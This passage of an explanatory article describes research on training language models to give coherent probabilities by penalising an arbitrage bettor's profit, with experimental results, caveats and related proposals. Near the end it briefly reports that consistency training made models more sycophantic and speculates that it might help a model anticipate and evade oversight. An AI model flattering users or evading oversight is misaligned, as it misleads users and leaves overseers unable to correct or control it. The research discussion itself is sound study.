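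Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the model has made no mistake, because style in the training text really is evidence about who is writing. But he replies that once people use the model, whoever asks the question chooses its style freely, so the style is no longer evidence about coffee. He requires equal prices only for versions of a question that the model's deployer has declared equivalent. He describes the problem as a mismatch between imitating authors, which training rewards, and giving dependable answers, which users need.

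The reply is convincing when a bettor picks the style for profit, but less so for ordinary users, whose wording can be informative. Someone who asks in British English when the football season starts probably means a different sport from someone who asks in American English. If a deployer wrongly declared the two questions equivalent, training would teach the model to ignore useful information.

### How the training works

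Dragonevskiy limits the bettor to small sets of logically related claims. Checking whether a large set of probabilities is fully coherent is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. A bettor limited to two claims can use a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two formats. A bettor limited to three can win money from some models that are safe from the first, because it can also use two claims and their conjunction, or a chain such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C".

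Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a precursor to this idea. Its test for probabilities of logical statements is whether traders with limited computing time can exploit them. Dragonevskiy uses much simpler traders, so training against them is practical.

The training program minimises

task loss + λ × (the bettor's profit) + μ × (p − t)².

The task loss measures errors on factual questions. In the last term, called the anchor, p is the model's probability for a claim of known truth, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The constants λ and μ set the weight of each penalty.

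For a claim and its negation, the bettor's profit per unit staked is half the distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, as with the rain tickets. For one claim in two formats, the profit is half the difference between the two probabilities. These formulas give the bettor's best result exactly, so the program doesn't need the search used in min-max training for images.

The bettor cannot profit from a model that answers 0.5 to everything, so the profit penalty alone doesn't make a model informative. The anchor is meant to keep the model from answering this way.

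### What happened in the experiments

Dragonevskiy first measured four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, without training them. They were already nearly coherent within a single format, where the adversary's median profits were at most 0.024. He had planned to abandon the project if the medians were below 0.05, but on closer inspection he found larger profits across formats. Between a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English, the average profit was 0.151 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest.

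The largest model's inconsistency was concentrated in a few topics. The adversary's median profit against it was zero on capital cities, but 0.43 on comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths, out of a possible 0.5. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model's answers are unstable when it is uncertain of the facts.

He then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, against the bettor but without the anchor. The bettor's median profit on negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a control model trained only on factual questions. But two of the four runs produced models that were consistent but uninformative. Some collapsed models gave every claim a probability near 0.5, and others gave extreme, mutually consistent probabilities that had little to do with the truth.

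Adding the anchor mostly solved this. The table shows the averages over ten runs, including a later test that used the anchor without the bettor.

| | Control | Anchor only | Anchor and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on a claim and its negation | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit on one claim in two formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The anchor alone more than halved the profit on negations, probably because it pulls a claim and its negation towards opposite truth values. It did not reduce the profit across formats, so that improvement came from the bettor. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with both penalties and 83.2% in the control. Eight of the ten runs met the stability target.

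The model also became somewhat more coherent about chains of three claims, which the bettor never used in training. The bettor's profit on these chains was 0.0036 before any training, 0.020 in the control and 0.0015 with the anchor and bettor. Ordinary training on facts had therefore made the model less coherent about chains, and adding the bettor made it more coherent than it was before any training.

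The remaining profit of 0.041 across formats is still substantial. It means the two formats gave probabilities about 8 percentage points apart on average, compared with 23 in the control, so a bettor who can choose the format would make about 8 cents on an average pair of $1 tickets.

The same training worked less well at 7 billion parameters. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but the profit across formats only halved, from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the target. The training also failed the accuracy and stability criteria. One of the four runs ended with 51% accuracy on facts, about the same as guessing. In a later trial, a weaker bettor or a stronger anchor prevented such a collapse, but Dragonevskiy tried each setting only twice.

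In another experiment, he replaced the exact formulas with a small network that had to learn which bets to make. It chose among four genuine sets of bets and four decoys, without being told which were which. The share of its budget that it put on genuine bets rose from about 50% to 75%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against it became about as coherent as it had with the exact formulas. Learning which bets to make matters because ordinary text doesn't come with a list of logically related claims.

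An alternative that takes less compute is to replace the model's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, without training it. Making two poor estimates agree doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, though. This method raised the untrained model's accuracy on negation pairs from 53% to 61%, but lowered it from 50% to 47% on claims in two formats.

### How much the results show

Low profit can be a misleading sign of coherence. A model that assigns probability 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation leaves this bettor no profit, even if the claim is false. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model was almost maximally confident about most claims, including claims about invented things, for which a probability near 0.5 would have been appropriate. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent coherence of larger models is misplaced confidence. SmolLM3, from a different model family, was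 more confident about real things than invented ones, so the problem may not affect every model.

Protection against new wordings was good but incomplete. Dragonevskiy trained a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, on negations that began with the Russian for "it is not the case that", and tested it on "it is false that". The median profit was almost exactly zero on the familiar wording. On the new one it was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the control. But this was the only new wording tested, and nobody searched for one that would earn the adversary more. The Go programs in the last section also did well until someone trained a new adversary against them.

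Dragonevskiy's single-author preprint has had no outside peer review, and the models he trained are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. He set his criteria before each run, but only his own records confirm the dates. The test claims used the same kinds of template as the training claims, and he did not test ordinary free text. His results are reasonable evidence that training against a bettor can make small models more coherent on the kinds of bet it uses, but weak evidence about anything broader.

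### Penalties for incoherent choices

Andrews proposes penalties for choices as well as for stated probabilities, though he has not yet trained a model with them. The penalty for probabilities would be the arbitrage profit, and the penalty for purchases would be 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index. The shopper who bought apples and loaves had an index of 0.8, so the penalty would be 0.2.

The money pump index measures what an adversary could extract, which may make it the more natural choice. But Andrews points out that it can jump when a purchase changes only slightly, which is inconvenient for training that works by small adjustments. Afriat's index changes smoothly, but can miss a contradiction when another basket costs exactly as much as the one the agent bought. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties with probability 1.

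His third penalty tests whether a single set of probabilities and a single risk-averse utility function could explain an agent's bets. Any contradiction in the bets depends on some payoffs being larger than others. The test multiplies the larger payoff in each comparison by a number e between 0 and 1, and drops the comparison if that payoff is no longer larger. The penalty is 1 minus the largest e at which no contradiction remains. If the shopper's apples and loaves were points paid out on heads and tails, every comparison would be between 2 points and 1, so the contradiction would disappear at e = 0.5 and the penalty would be 0.5.

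Andrews would also describe each problem in several ways and count any contradictions between the answers as violations. A model could then reduce its penalty only by becoming both more stable and more coherent. He would compare answers only within one assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because a model playing different roles needn't give the same answers. He stresses that a model with no penalty could still have terrible beliefs and goals.

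Training against a bettor may not be the only way to make a model more coherent. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of real forecasting questions and found that its arbitrage violations fell, though they had not targeted coherence. Andrews and Sarkar also discuss changes to training that might make forecasts more coherent.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for training on groups of answers in *Position*. Their objective adds a score for how well the answers to related questions fit together. Like Dragonevskiy's, it keeps an ordinary task loss so that the model stays informative. They argue that checking whether two answers agree is easier than answering each question correctly, so existing models could do much of the checking.

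Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that training for consistency could make a model rigid where context should matter, and they cite an experiment in which it made models more sycophantic. More speculatively, strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might lead a model to represent itself as a lasting agent, which could help it anticipate and evade oversight. They don't consider this decisive, because a model that reliably describes its own behaviour should be easier to audit.

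### From stated probabilities to trades

Coherent probabilities don't guarantee coherent preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money even when it is certain about everything, so correcting its probabilities would not help. A model may also fail to act on the probabilities it states. Andrews cites experiments by Yamin and colleagues in which language models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices.

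Training can bring a model's statements and behaviour closer together if it directly targets their agreement. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) first taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with a different bias towards heads or tails. For half of the coins, the model saw only flips, never a stated bias. They then rewarded it for stating biases that matched the flips it produced. For coins left out of this second stage, R² between the biases it stated and the biases of its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

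Pres and colleagues also trained a model to follow its own stated rules about which requests it would refuse. Its failure rate on a standard test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and it did not refuse many more harmless ones. A developer might similarly train a shopping program to buy according to its stated values. But the tests covered single responses, and a model that follows its rules in each response could still make a series of trades that loses money.

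A series of trades could be easier for a model than separate questions, because a model that can see its earlier trades can make later ones fit them, as in Goldstein's single conversation. It could also be harder, because an adversary can accept a small profit now to lead the model to a choice that is easier to exploit. Dragonevskiy's penalty covers one small set of bets at a time, so it doesn't train the model to avoid being led there. To train against this, a developer would have to penalise the total loss over the series.
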